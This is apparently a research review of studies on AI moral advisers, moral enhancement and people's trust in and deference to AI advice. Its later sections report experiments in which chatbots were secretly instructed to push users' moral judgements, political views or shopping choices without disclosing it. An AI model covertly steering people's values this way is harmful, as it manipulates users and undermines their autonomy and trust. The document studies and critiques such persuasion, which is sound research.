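Only one of these studies compares an AI with biological methods of changing moral character. In *Artificial Moral Advisor and Moral Enhancement*, Liu, Moore and Wilks (2024) surveyed 301 people in the United Kingdom about five methods: an artificial moral advisor, a drug, an implant under the skin, a brain implant and gene therapy. The stories concerned the virtues of patience, courage, humility, generosity and honesty. Most people would call these traits part of moral character, unlike most of the traits in the earlier studies.

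The patience story closely resembles the manager's case. Sam is writing a report with a colleague who, a week later, still hasn't produced their share. Without the enhancement, Sam would have reacted angrily, but with it Sam readily thinks of circumstances that might explain the delay. In the AI version, an external device picks up information from Sam's surroundings and gives moral advice, for example by helping Sam notice an emotion and its cause. In the story, the technology is safe and effective, and people choose freely whether to use it.

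Participants judged how morally acceptable each method was and how responsible the enhanced person was. The researchers also measured five things that might explain these judgements:

- **Biological alteration**, or how far the method changes the body.
- **Violation of essentialism**, or roughly how far it tampers with human nature.
- **Effort-saving**, or how much work it spares the person.
- **Efficacy**, or how well it works.
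- **Familiarity** with the method.

People found the AI adviser more acceptable than the biological methods. They found a method less acceptable the more they thought it altered the body, and more acceptable the better they thought it worked. The summary of results does not list violation of essentialism or effort-saving among the influences on acceptability. These two factors may still have had some effect, but bodily change seems to have been the main obstacle.

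The AI adviser did well against gene therapy and brain implants, which are more invasive, but this doesn't mean that people like the idea of an AI shaping their morals. Liu and colleagues did not include a human mentor, a book or a course in anger management, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the AI to ordinary ways of becoming more patient. The adviser was also the only method that worked by giving advice. Participants may have accepted it because Sam could ignore the advice, as well as because it stayed outside the body. Sam would not have that choice with an AI that changed Sam's values without Sam noticing.

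The results on responsibility are harder to interpret. The 2024 slides link the AI adviser with "greater attribution of moral responsibility" but don't specify whose responsibility. They also report that people held the biomedically enhanced person almost entirely responsible, and they raise the possibility of "AI-scapegoating". This suggests that participants shifted some responsibility from the person to the AI. The titles of later talks support that reading. By 2025, Liu was presenting the work as showing that AI moral enhancement "gains approval but undermines moral responsibility". The finding about acceptability still appears to hold, but Liu still listed a study of moral enhancement only as a working paper, and there is no published article to check the size of the effect against.

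### How many people would refuse at any benefit?

In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) used a much larger survey to measure how common outright refusal is. Each of 5,556 American adults read about one imaginary technology. The researchers randomly varied whether it improved appearance, health or productivity, whether it was an implant or a genetic change, whether its side effects were mild or severe, and whether it restored an ability or enhanced it. They kept the change in ability the same for restoration and enhancement. None of the technologies changed a moral trait.

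About 53 per cent of participants said they would adopt the technology they had read about. Presenting it as an enhancement instead of a restoration lowered this share by about five percentage points, as much as describing its side effects as severe.

The researchers then asked people who had refused a health or productivity technology how large the benefit would have to be to change their minds. About 28 per cent of everyone who had read about these technologies said they would not adopt them at any benefit. This refusal was about 9 percentage points more common when the technology was an enhancement, and 3.5 points more common when the side effects were severe. In explaining their answers, these people mentioned human nature, moral boundaries and dependence far more than adopters did. Immordino and colleagues think many of them hold a protected value, one that a person will not trade for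 any amount of something else. Saying "never" in a survey has no consequences, so some of them might behave differently if a safe treatment became available. But their reasons suggest that better safety alone would not persuade many of them.

Even so, only about 6 per cent favoured a ban, while about 44 per cent preferred strict regulation short of one. Most of those who would never adopt the technology themselves did not want to forbid it to others. As in the study by Riis and colleagues, what people would refuse for themselves poorly predicted what they thought should be illegal.

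Objections to enhancement may also weaken as it becomes more common. In *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction*, Martín, Rueda and colleagues told participants what share of the people who might benefit from a drug or procedure already used it, ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. When more people used it, participants drew less of a moral distinction between treating a patient and enhancing a healthy person. The paper gives the historical example of coffee, which an Ottoman sultan banned from public consumption in his capital in the seventeenth century but hardly anyone now regards as morally suspect. The study tested improvements to thinking, mood, body and appearance, so it is uncertain whether the finding applies to technologies that alter honesty or compassion.

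### Is the problem the self, the body or the lack of effort?

Someone who refuses a kindness pill might fear becoming a different person, object to a drug acting on her brain, or think that kindness from a pill wouldn't be worth much. These reasons have different implications for AI, because an AI adviser on a phone doesn't enter the body but could still change who someone is.

The clearest evidence for a threat to identity comes from comparisons in which the method stays the same. Riis and colleagues offered a pill for every trait, so a dislike of pills can't explain why people refused some more than others. Similarly, *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* reports that people were less willing to use devices that connect the brain to a computer when the purpose was to improve their thinking rather than their movement or senses. The paper's explanation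 is that people see the brain as the seat of identity and moral agency, but people might simply have more use for better movement or eyesight. The result with the enabling taglines is more convincing because both the pill and the trait stayed the same.

The best evidence that bodily intrusion matters is the finding by Liu and colleagues that people judged methods less acceptable the more they altered the body. In the American survey, genetic technologies were, if anything, slightly more popular than implants, but this doesn't contradict the finding, because both enter or alter the body and the survey included nothing that stayed outside it. The results from Haslam and colleagues fit less easily, because brain stimulation, including the non-invasive kind that doesn't break the skin, lost the most support when people thought morally. Some apparent concern about the body may therefore be concern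 about anything that acts directly on the brain. An AI adviser also changes the brain, as any conversation does, but people may not think of advice that way.

In *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) kept the goal the same and changed the method. They had 293 Americans read about a 13-year-old who bullies another student and is offered a programme to increase empathy. The child would either take a pill or play a video game every day for four weeks. The researchers concluded that "means matter morally". However, the pill both enters the body and requires less effort than the game. A version in which the child had to practise empathy while taking the pill would help to separate these two differences.

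The worry about effort is an old one in sport and education. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues set out the argument in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*. An achievement has value, or deserves praise, because the person reached it largely through their own effort and ability. An enhancer reduces the part that effort and ability play, so the achievement is worth less, just as reaching a summit by helicopter is worth less than climbing to it. The philosopher Michael Sandel says that any credit for such a success belongs "to the pharmacist". Others object to the loss of risk, since people value success partly because they could have failed.

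Gordon and colleagues think kindness can be treated as an achievement because we admire people who work at becoming better, even though people should try to be kind for others' sake and not for praise. They accept that the argument about achievement would probably apply to a pill that made people good almost infallibly, but they think it has much less force when a technology only helps with work the person still has to do. Their examples include virtual reality that builds empathy, psychedelic drugs used as part of moral learning, and "Socratic AI", a proposed system for moral improvement. They assume that these technologies work roughly as advertised, which nobody has yet established.

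By this standard, the manager deserves a good deal of credit if he still has to hold back an angry message until morning, and less if he sends whatever the adviser drafts without reading it. He remains patient on days when he doesn't use the adviser, which suggests that he has done some of the work himself.

The survey evidence does not clearly match this argument. Gordon and colleagues' reasoning implies that someone who improves with an AI's help should keep more credit than someone who takes a pill. Yet participants in the study by Liu and colleagues seem to have held the biomedically enhanced person almost entirely responsible, and to have been more inclined to shift responsibility to the AI. This may be because an adviser that suggested a kind act can plausibly share responsibility for it, while a pill can't. Responsibility for an act is also different from credit for becoming a better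 person. The manager's colleagues might thank the AI for a tactful email and still admire him for learning to control his temper.

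## Do people trust and follow moral advice from AI?

In the study by Liu and colleagues, people found an AI adviser more acceptable than a drug or an implant, but they had no human adviser to compare it with. Other experiments compare AI and human advisers, and some also measure whether people follow the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which concerns how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from reliance, acting on that party's advice. The two can differ, since people tend to say that they trust an AI less than a human on moral questions, yet its advice changes their answers.

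### Advice about a crying baby

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read moral dilemmas and then an adviser's recommendation. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding the group. A utilitarian adviser recommended killing one person to save several, for the sake of "the greater good". A non-utilitarian adviser rejected this because "killing people is just wrong".

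Each participant saw two advisers, either both human experts or both AI systems, and rated each one's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The human and AI advisers gave the same advice for the same reasons, but participants trusted the AI less. They were also less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. The gap in trust was modest, with the type of adviser accounting for about 4 per cent of the relevant variation.

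People also trusted the utilitarian adviser less in dilemmas like the one about the baby, where the death is the means of saving the others. They trusted that adviser more when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with six hospital patients into a room with one. Participants were also more likely to favour the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas (70 per cent) than in the others (42 per cent). After the researchers took account of whether each participant agreed with the advice, people trusted utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of dilemma.

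Agreement was still by far the strongest influence on trust. In dilemmas like the baby's, it accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation, compared with about 1 per cent for whether the adviser was human. People evidently don't always distrust utilitarian advice. An older experiment with robots, *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), found that people trusted advisers who recommended sacrificing one person for the common good more than those who recommended doing nothing (4.66 against 3.92 on a 7-point scale).

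Participants in the British study also expected to agree with an AI's future advice less often than with a human's, even when they had agreed with its advice so far, as though that advice had been good by luck. The statistical evidence for this was weaker than for the gap in trust, but one person expressed a similar doubt in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethics, writing, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others in that study agreed with the robot's recommendation but gave their own reasons. The manager might therefore gain less confidence in an AI adviser than in a human mentor after the same run of good suggestions.

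### Does the result hold elsewhere, and with other humans?

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), by Scott Claessens, Everett and colleagues, extends the comparison to 6,896 people in 12 countries. According to a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, people generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian rather than deontological (based on duties and rules). They still moved their moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

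Studies that compare AI with human advisers often use an expert as the human, and the results might differ with someone else. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that people in both China and the United States trusted AI less than people close to them but more than distant acquaintances and strangers. The study measured general trust, not trust in moral advice, but people might reasonably rank AI moral advisers the same way.

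Distrust also seems weaker when people can judge the advice itself. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's answers to dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column, with the columnist's own. The 187 judges, who included MBA students and a panel of scholars and clergy, rated the two sets of answers about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when given a direct choice. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, the research shows that attitudes change once people see how good the guidance can be.

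People who ask AI for personal advice are often satisfied with it. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports an October 2026 poll by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank. More than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. They had chosen to ask AI, so they were probably already more favourable to it.

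*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI, even though they already have a source of moral authority. The main explanation in the study's statistical model was that religious people tend to seek moral guidance from many sources. They also saw AI as having more moral authority, which explained a smaller part of the difference.

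### Following an adviser one trusts less

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, measured trust and influence in the same people. They used everyday dilemmas rather than dilemmas about killing. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In their first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six such dilemmas, each followed by four sentences of advice. Some read only altruistic advice, such as keeping the promise to the uncle, and others read only selfish advice. GPT-4o had written all of the advice, but the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

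Participants who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Whether they thought the adviser was a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference to how much the advice influenced them. But they rated the philosopher's moral advice as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for the AI). They also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, though only when the advice was altruistic.

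The study was too small to establish that the two advisers were equally persuasive, as Landes and colleagues describe them. The estimated difference in influence was about 2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so one adviser could have been considerably more persuasive than the other. This study was also the only one of the three that the researchers had not preregistered.

Other research supports this conclusion. Landes and colleagues and Myers and Everett both describe an earlier experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in which advice about sacrificing one person to save others influenced people just as much when it was attributed to ChatGPT as when it was attributed to a human. A doctoral dissertation by Wolff reports four studies that found no meaningful difference in how much AI and human advisers persuaded people. In the fourth study, participants made a decision,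 received advice and decided again. They changed their minds more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and especially when they found it helpful, whether it came from an AI or a human.

*A moral Turing test* seems to show the opposite. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or a language model had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with those they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. But participants may have guessed that an AI wrote a justification because they disagreed with it. Landes and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

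### Do good reasons make a difference?

If trust in the adviser doesn't explain why people follow advice, perhaps they follow it because the reasons convince them. The difference matters for value change because someone who merely defers may not understand why the new judgement is right, as in Paul's example of relying on experts. Landes and colleagues note that some philosophers also consider moral deference inauthentic.

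Their second study, with 490 people, varied how good the adviser's earlier advice had been. Participants first answered a dilemma about a laptop or a used car. They then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Finally, everyone saw sensible advice that GPT-4o had written about the original dilemma for the first study, and answered the dilemma again.

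The third study, with 663 people, used only the useful chatbot and only selfish advice, but varied the reasons given. One group read the original argument for selling the laptop online. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length. The third group read that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

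The table shows how far answers moved on the 100-point scale. The second study's figures are sums of the estimates in its statistical model, and the third study's figure for good reasons is calculated from the reported averages.

| What participants read | Average change (minus = more selfish) |
|---|---|
| Second study: altruistic advice, chatbot previously useful | +6 |
| Second study: altruistic advice, chatbot previously useless | +11 |
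| Second study: selfish advice, chatbot previously useful | −18 |
| Second study: selfish advice, chatbot previously useless | −18 |
| Third study: selfish advice with good reasons | −10 |
| Third study: selfish advice with no reasons | −7 |
| Third study: selfish advice with absurd reasons | +7 |

Selfish advice swayed people just as much when it came from the chatbot that had earlier recommended dancing as when it came from the useful version. They rated its earlier advice 71 points lower than others rated the useful version's (*d* = 3.44), and at the end they still trusted it less and were less willing to follow its advice. The experiment shows that low trust gives little protection against one plausible answer, but not that people would obey an adviser they consider hopeless, because their opinion of the chatbot rose after they read the sensible advice.

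In the third study, advice with good reasons moved people about 3 points further than advice with no reasons, a difference small enough to be chance. Absurd reasons pushed people away from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal and advise caution about it, but advice with absurd reasons clearly failed to persuade. They conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation when it "seems good enough", and stop deferring when something in it is obviously wrong. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that adding a justification did not make advice about a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive, a result they first reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025).

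The evidence for deference is less direct than it looks, because participants already knew the best reason for selling the laptop online. The "no reasons" text even reminded them that they could get $300 instead of $200. A recommendation might have led some of them to give this reason more weight rather than to defer to the AI. A better test would use dilemmas in which participants don't already know the decisive reason.

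The changes were also limited. In the third study, people who read good reasons or no reasons began about 25 points on the altruistic side of the midpoint and ended about 17 points on the same side, so on average they still thought the uncle should get the laptop. Selfish advice may have had the larger effect partly because most people started near the altruistic end and had more room to move the other way. Participants changed their answer to one question within a single session, which doesn't show that their values changed or that they became more selfish people.

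Participants mostly said that the AI had not affected their answers, although it had. Those who read good reasons reported rethinking more than those who read none, but their answers hardly changed more. A survey asking people whether AI influences their moral judgements would therefore probably underestimate its influence.

### Why do people doubt that AI can know their morals?

An AI that acts on extrapolated values needs to know more about a person than an adviser recommending a laptop does, because it has to describe the person's present values before it can work out where they would lead. In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, Purcell and Bonnefon (2023) studied a related use of AI, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and scores their moral character or values, as could happen in a government's social credit system or on a dating profile.

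In the first of four experiments, 446 people in the United Kingdom rated how acceptable it would be for AI to score various traits. For moral traits, 40 per cent of answers were on the unacceptable side and 26 per cent on the acceptable side. Scoring was somewhat more acceptable for non-moral traits and less acceptable for mental health. People objected more to scores for bad traits, such as racism, than for good ones, such as benevolence. The better they thought AI would be at scoring a trait, the more acceptable they found the scoring.

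The next two experiments tested whether people think their own morals are unusual. The researchers used answers from 131,015 earlier respondents to define 16 moral profiles, based on whether a person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They gave 495 new participants the same questionnaire, described each person's profile to them, and showed them a bar chart of how common the 16 profiles were, with the bars unlabelled. Participants then guessed which bar was theirs. Eighty-eight per cent underestimated how common their profile was, and very few thought they had one of the most common profiles. Another 496 people, who could earn money for a correct guess, made much the same mistake.

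Some of this error would arise even if everyone guessed at random. More people belong to the common profiles, so a random guess is more likely to be too low than too high. The 88 per cent figure therefore overstates how far people exaggerate their uniqueness. Still, the shortage of guesses at the tallest bars suggests that many people do exaggerate it.

In the last experiment, 506 people tended to expect AI to make more mistakes with unusual moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they expected this, the worse they thought AI would do with their own profiles. Purcell and Bonnefon conclude that people may keep resisting moral scoring even as it becomes more accurate, because they will still think of themselves as exceptions.

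Elena might respond in the same way to the prediction that she would eventually give up the pig slaughter. She could accept that people who learn more about pigs often stop eating them but still think her reasons for going to the farm are too particular for an AI to understand. If her values are more ordinary than she believes, she might reject an accurate prediction. People also rate their own true selves as morally better than the average person's, so an unflattering prediction could seem even more mistaken to her.

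But Elena could be less resistant to her assistant than to a scoring system, for two reasons. The assistant has years of conversations with her, which should reduce the worry that it treats her as typical. It also gives its conclusion to her, not to an employer or a government. Some of the opposition to scoring may come from fear of what others would do with the score. Purcell and Bonnefon also did not compare AI with human judges, so participants might have objected just as much to a stranger scoring their morals.

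### Does a more intelligent AI seem more moral?

People's trust in AI could change as AI systems become more capable. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants, on whether people infer that an intelligent AI is also moral. Many AI safety researchers warn against that inference because of the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If so, an AI could become more capable without acquiring better goals.

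In one study, 362 British people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In both versions, the character began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a scientific breakthrough. The researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards, so that the word would not suggest kindness. Before and after the change, participants rated the character's moral competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to help, avoid harm and be fair).

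Participants thought that the increase in intelligence greatly improved moral competence, which is reasonable, since understanding norms takes some intelligence. But they also thought it increased moral motivation, and more for the AI (*d* = 1.07) than for the man (*d* = 0.56). Trust in the AI rose by a similar amount (*d* = 1.05), while trust in the man hardly changed (*d* = 0.12). In another study, which asked directly what greater intelligence would change, people again expected both moral competence and moral motivation to improve. Those who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness.

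Judging an AI adviser's intentions by its intelligence may often give the right answer at present. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems now in use tend to match human moral judgements better. They attribute this mainly to deliberate safety training, so this approach could fail for a capable system without such training. Someone relying on it would have no way to tell the difference.

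It is still too early to predict that trust will rise as AI improves. The large increase in trust came when OmegaAI went from very low to superhuman intelligence, but people now compare capable systems with slightly more capable ones. A pilot study is more relevant because it started from an AI comparable to current models. In that study, greater intelligence made the AI seem more moral but also more dangerous, and the increase in trust came from a version in which the AI's morality improved. Results on danger were inconsistent across the studies. In the study with OmegaAI and Tom, greater intelligence made the AI seem very slightly less dangerous (*d* = −0.17), but people who were asked directly expected the danger to grow (*d* = 0.46).

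More trust might also have a greater effect on how often people ask for advice than on how far each answer moves them. In the experiment with AdviceAI, people were more willing to follow a chatbot that had been useful before, but its selfish advice moved them no further than selfish advice from a chatbot that had been useless. If that holds outside the laboratory, a manager who comes to see his AI adviser as wise might consult it daily instead of monthly, and its total influence on him could grow even if no single answer became more persuasive.

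## Can AI change moral values without people noticing or objecting?

In the experiments on selling a laptop, participants knew that an adviser was recommending something, even if they underestimated its effect on them. An AI could also steer people's values without telling them. For example, the manager's employer might secretly instruct his adviser to make him gentler, while he thinks it is only helping him prepare for meetings. He might never notice, or he might notice and not mind.

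### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested covert persuasion on 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about eight acts, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment the person deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

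In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. If the first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for example by pointing to the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for severity, for example by pointing to foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a control chatbot discussed unrelated topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

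Of the 47 people who came back, 21 had rated all four acts they discussed 5 or higher, so a low rating never prompted the chatbot to argue for severity with them. The table shows average ratings for the other 26.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for severity | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

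Among all 47, the ratings in the leniency rounds fell slightly further, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then 6.81. Neither push moved the average past the midpoint of the scale. People who had thought an act seriously wrong still did, and those who had thought it minor still leaned that way.

Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings did not change detectably between the second and third measurements. The claim rests on larger values of Cohen's *d* at the follow-up, and several of the reported values don't fit the other figures. For the overall comparison between the persuasive and control rounds straight after the conversations, the paper gives *d* = 0.181 and a test statistic of *t*(50) = 3.514. When each person takes part in both conditions, a common way to calculate *d* is to divide *t* by the square root of the number of people, here 51:

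$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{3.514}{\sqrt{51}} \approx 0.49$$

So the immediate effect was larger than the paper's figure suggests. Other reported effect sizes look too high. For the push towards severity, the paper reports a *d* of 1.576 straight afterwards and 2.269 at the follow-up (2.069 in the abstract). Dividing the change in the average ratings by their typical spread gives about 0.95 both times, so the effect doesn't appear to have grown.

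### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

A participant who would usually rate an act at about 6 might give it an 8 one day because she is in a bad mood or has misread the story. If she rates it again later, her answer will probably be closer to 6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: extreme first answers drift towards the middle without any persuasion. In this experiment the chatbot always pushed in the same direction as the drift, because the first rating decided which way it pushed. The steady average in the control rounds doesn't rule this out, because it mixes high and low first ratings, whose drifts can cancel out.

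Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and tested for it in their supplement. They split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below, and compared each group with the persuasive rounds that started on the same side. Straight after the conversations, ratings had changed only in the persuasive rounds, so regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

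The two-week result is less secure. Between the second and third measurements, control ratings that had started above 5 also fell, although nobody had argued for leniency, while ratings in the leniency rounds held steady. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the control ratings could also have been catching up. Comparing each group's total change from first rating to follow-up would settle this, but they don't report that comparison against these matched controls.

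Their overall measure of persuasion has a similar flaw. It divides each change by the first rating. In the persuasive rounds, any movement in the chatbot's direction counts as positive, whether up or down. In the control rounds, rises count as positive and falls as negative. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, and first ratings of 8 and 2 drift to 7 and 3. The measure would average 0.31 in the persuasive rounds and 0.19 in the control rounds, so drift alone would look like persuasion.

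Even the immediate effect may not be entirely due to the chatbot's persuasion. Participants had five more minutes to think about the act in the persuasive rounds, whereas in the others they talked about pets. The chatbot also had instructions to ask for their reasons and help them reach a rating that was "more justified and more reflective". Extra thought might have softened some hasty judgements without any persuasion. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would be a better test, because the chatbot would then sometimes argue that a harsh judgement wasn't harsh enough.

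Judgments of these acts were also easy to change, because the researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, with only moderate confidence. The experiment gives good evidence that a short conversation can change how people judge a borderline act immediately afterwards, but it doesn't establish that the change lasts.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

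Participants in Hong Kong had to discuss the act the chatbot was meant to argue about. In everyday use, a chatbot with a hidden aim has to wait for a suitable topic or risk looking odd. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied this with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used a chatbot the researchers had built.

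After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once in a conversation, and in a sentence or two. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers also assigned 632 of them to a single conversation at the end of the eight weeks, in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, and about four in five took part.

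| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the hidden arguments may have had no effect on support for the payment. One reason for the small estimate is that 40 per cent of the people assigned to receive the arguments never did, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

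The comparison doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weak, because the open conversation was also longer, stayed on the subject and took place just before participants answered the questions. A smaller experiment in the same project helps separate the effects of these differences. During the first four weeks, the researchers gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions to present social media favourably to some of them, chosen at random, and it gave the others a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

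This experiment avoids both problems with the Hong Kong study, because the push was assigned at random and both groups discussed the same subject. With more than 2,500 people at the follow-up, it is also better evidence that the effect of a slanted conversation can last for weeks. But about two-fifths of the effect had disappeared by then, and an opinion about social media is very different from a moral value. The main experiment can't show how long its effects last, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned second follow-up after finding that the hidden arguments had so little effect.

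### Is a changed answer a changed value?

The Hong Kong experiment measured judgments of individual cases, and the American one measured views about a policy. Both can change while a person's values stay the same. Someone might judge the teacher with the ruler less harshly after the chatbot points out how much pressure teachers are under, but still believe as firmly as before that adults shouldn't hit children. They would have changed their mind only about how much this teacher is to blame.

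Policy views depend partly on values and partly on predictions about what a policy would do. A voter who prizes self-reliance might oppose a basic income because he expects it to make people stop working. If a chatbot convinces him that the payments would help people start businesses, he could come to support the policy because of the same value.

A lasting value should affect a person's behavior in situations the AI never mentioned. Evidence of this in the manager would be that he also became more patient with his children, gave up something he wanted in order to stay patient, and was still acting this way months later.

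Teng and colleagues asked participants to re-rate only the same eight acts, so their results can't show whether leniency towards the teacher would extend to anyone else. The closest check is the rating of deserved punishment, which we might also expect to change if participants had come to care more or less about such acts in general. The pushes towards leniency did not detectably change these ratings, and the pushes towards severity raised them only at the follow-up. The researchers reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality, and that deciding on a punishment is a separate step from judging an act. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that the conversations changed particular answers more than a general outlook.

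Many changed verdicts could still add up to a changed value. A manager who excuses one late report after another may eventually think of himself as someone who puts patience first. Neither experiment was designed to detect this kind of gradual change.

### Do people notice?

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but they never asked whether the chatbot had been trying to change anyone's mind. They inferred this lack of awareness from ratings of how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, which did not differ detectably between the persuasive and control versions. But someone can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view and still like it, and it is hard to know what "convincing" would mean for a chat about cats and dogs. With 53 participants, the study could also have missed a difference in how the two chatbots seemed to people.

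Velez and colleagues asked participants more directly about persuasion and bias. People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction agreed slightly more than the control group that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by about 0.13 and 0.12 points on five-point scales. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as the control group did and had used it about as often. These averages can't be used to tell how many people had noticed anything. Everyone had also read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

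Persuasion was far more noticeable in the open conversation, where participants were much more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations compared with people who had an unrelated chat). The open conversation still changed their views about ten times as much as the hidden arguments did, so people can evidently be persuaded even when they notice the attempt.

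An explicit warning seems to give more protection. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a campaign's chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.8 points (*d* = 0.25). People given this warning argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no such effect. This fits the earlier finding that labelling advice as coming from an AI did not detectably change how much it influenced people. Telling the manager that his adviser is an AI would probably matter less than telling him that his employer wants it to make him gentler.

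Disclosure may also change people's opinion of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to users' bodily signals. After the researchers revealed this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the effect on their attitudes was less clear. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so the ratings might have dropped anyway.

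Sometimes people don't notice the influence and are content with the result. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,012 participants in total, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. The shoppers mostly didn't recognise the persuasion, and they stood behind their choices as often as people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. Choosing a product is much less serious than changing one's morals, but the result shows that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody interfered.

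### How often does it happen in real conversations?

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in their 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. They count people's value judgements as distorted when the judgements are "inauthentic to their values". In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. She understands how important the forest is, but a conversation with an AI pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. The opposite pressure would count too, so the definition doesn't depend on which side is right.

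The researchers' framework assumes that people have authentic values to depart from. They say that each person must discover these for themselves, and cite Carl Rogers, the therapist who believed in a true self behind a false front. The framework therefore relies on something close to the true self, whose existence is in doubt. Authentic values could also be read more weakly, as the fairly stable principles that guide a person's choices.

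Those principles are rarely clear from a conversation, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, or how far users handed their moral judgements over to the AI. Asking for reassurance three times about lapses such as forgetting a friend's birthday counted as mild. A single very confident verdict from the AI on a major decision, such as telling a student that his parents are right and he should choose engineering over art, could count as moderate. Asking more than forty times whether one is a good person counted as severe. Cases where the AI merely agreed with a judgement the user had already expressed did not count.

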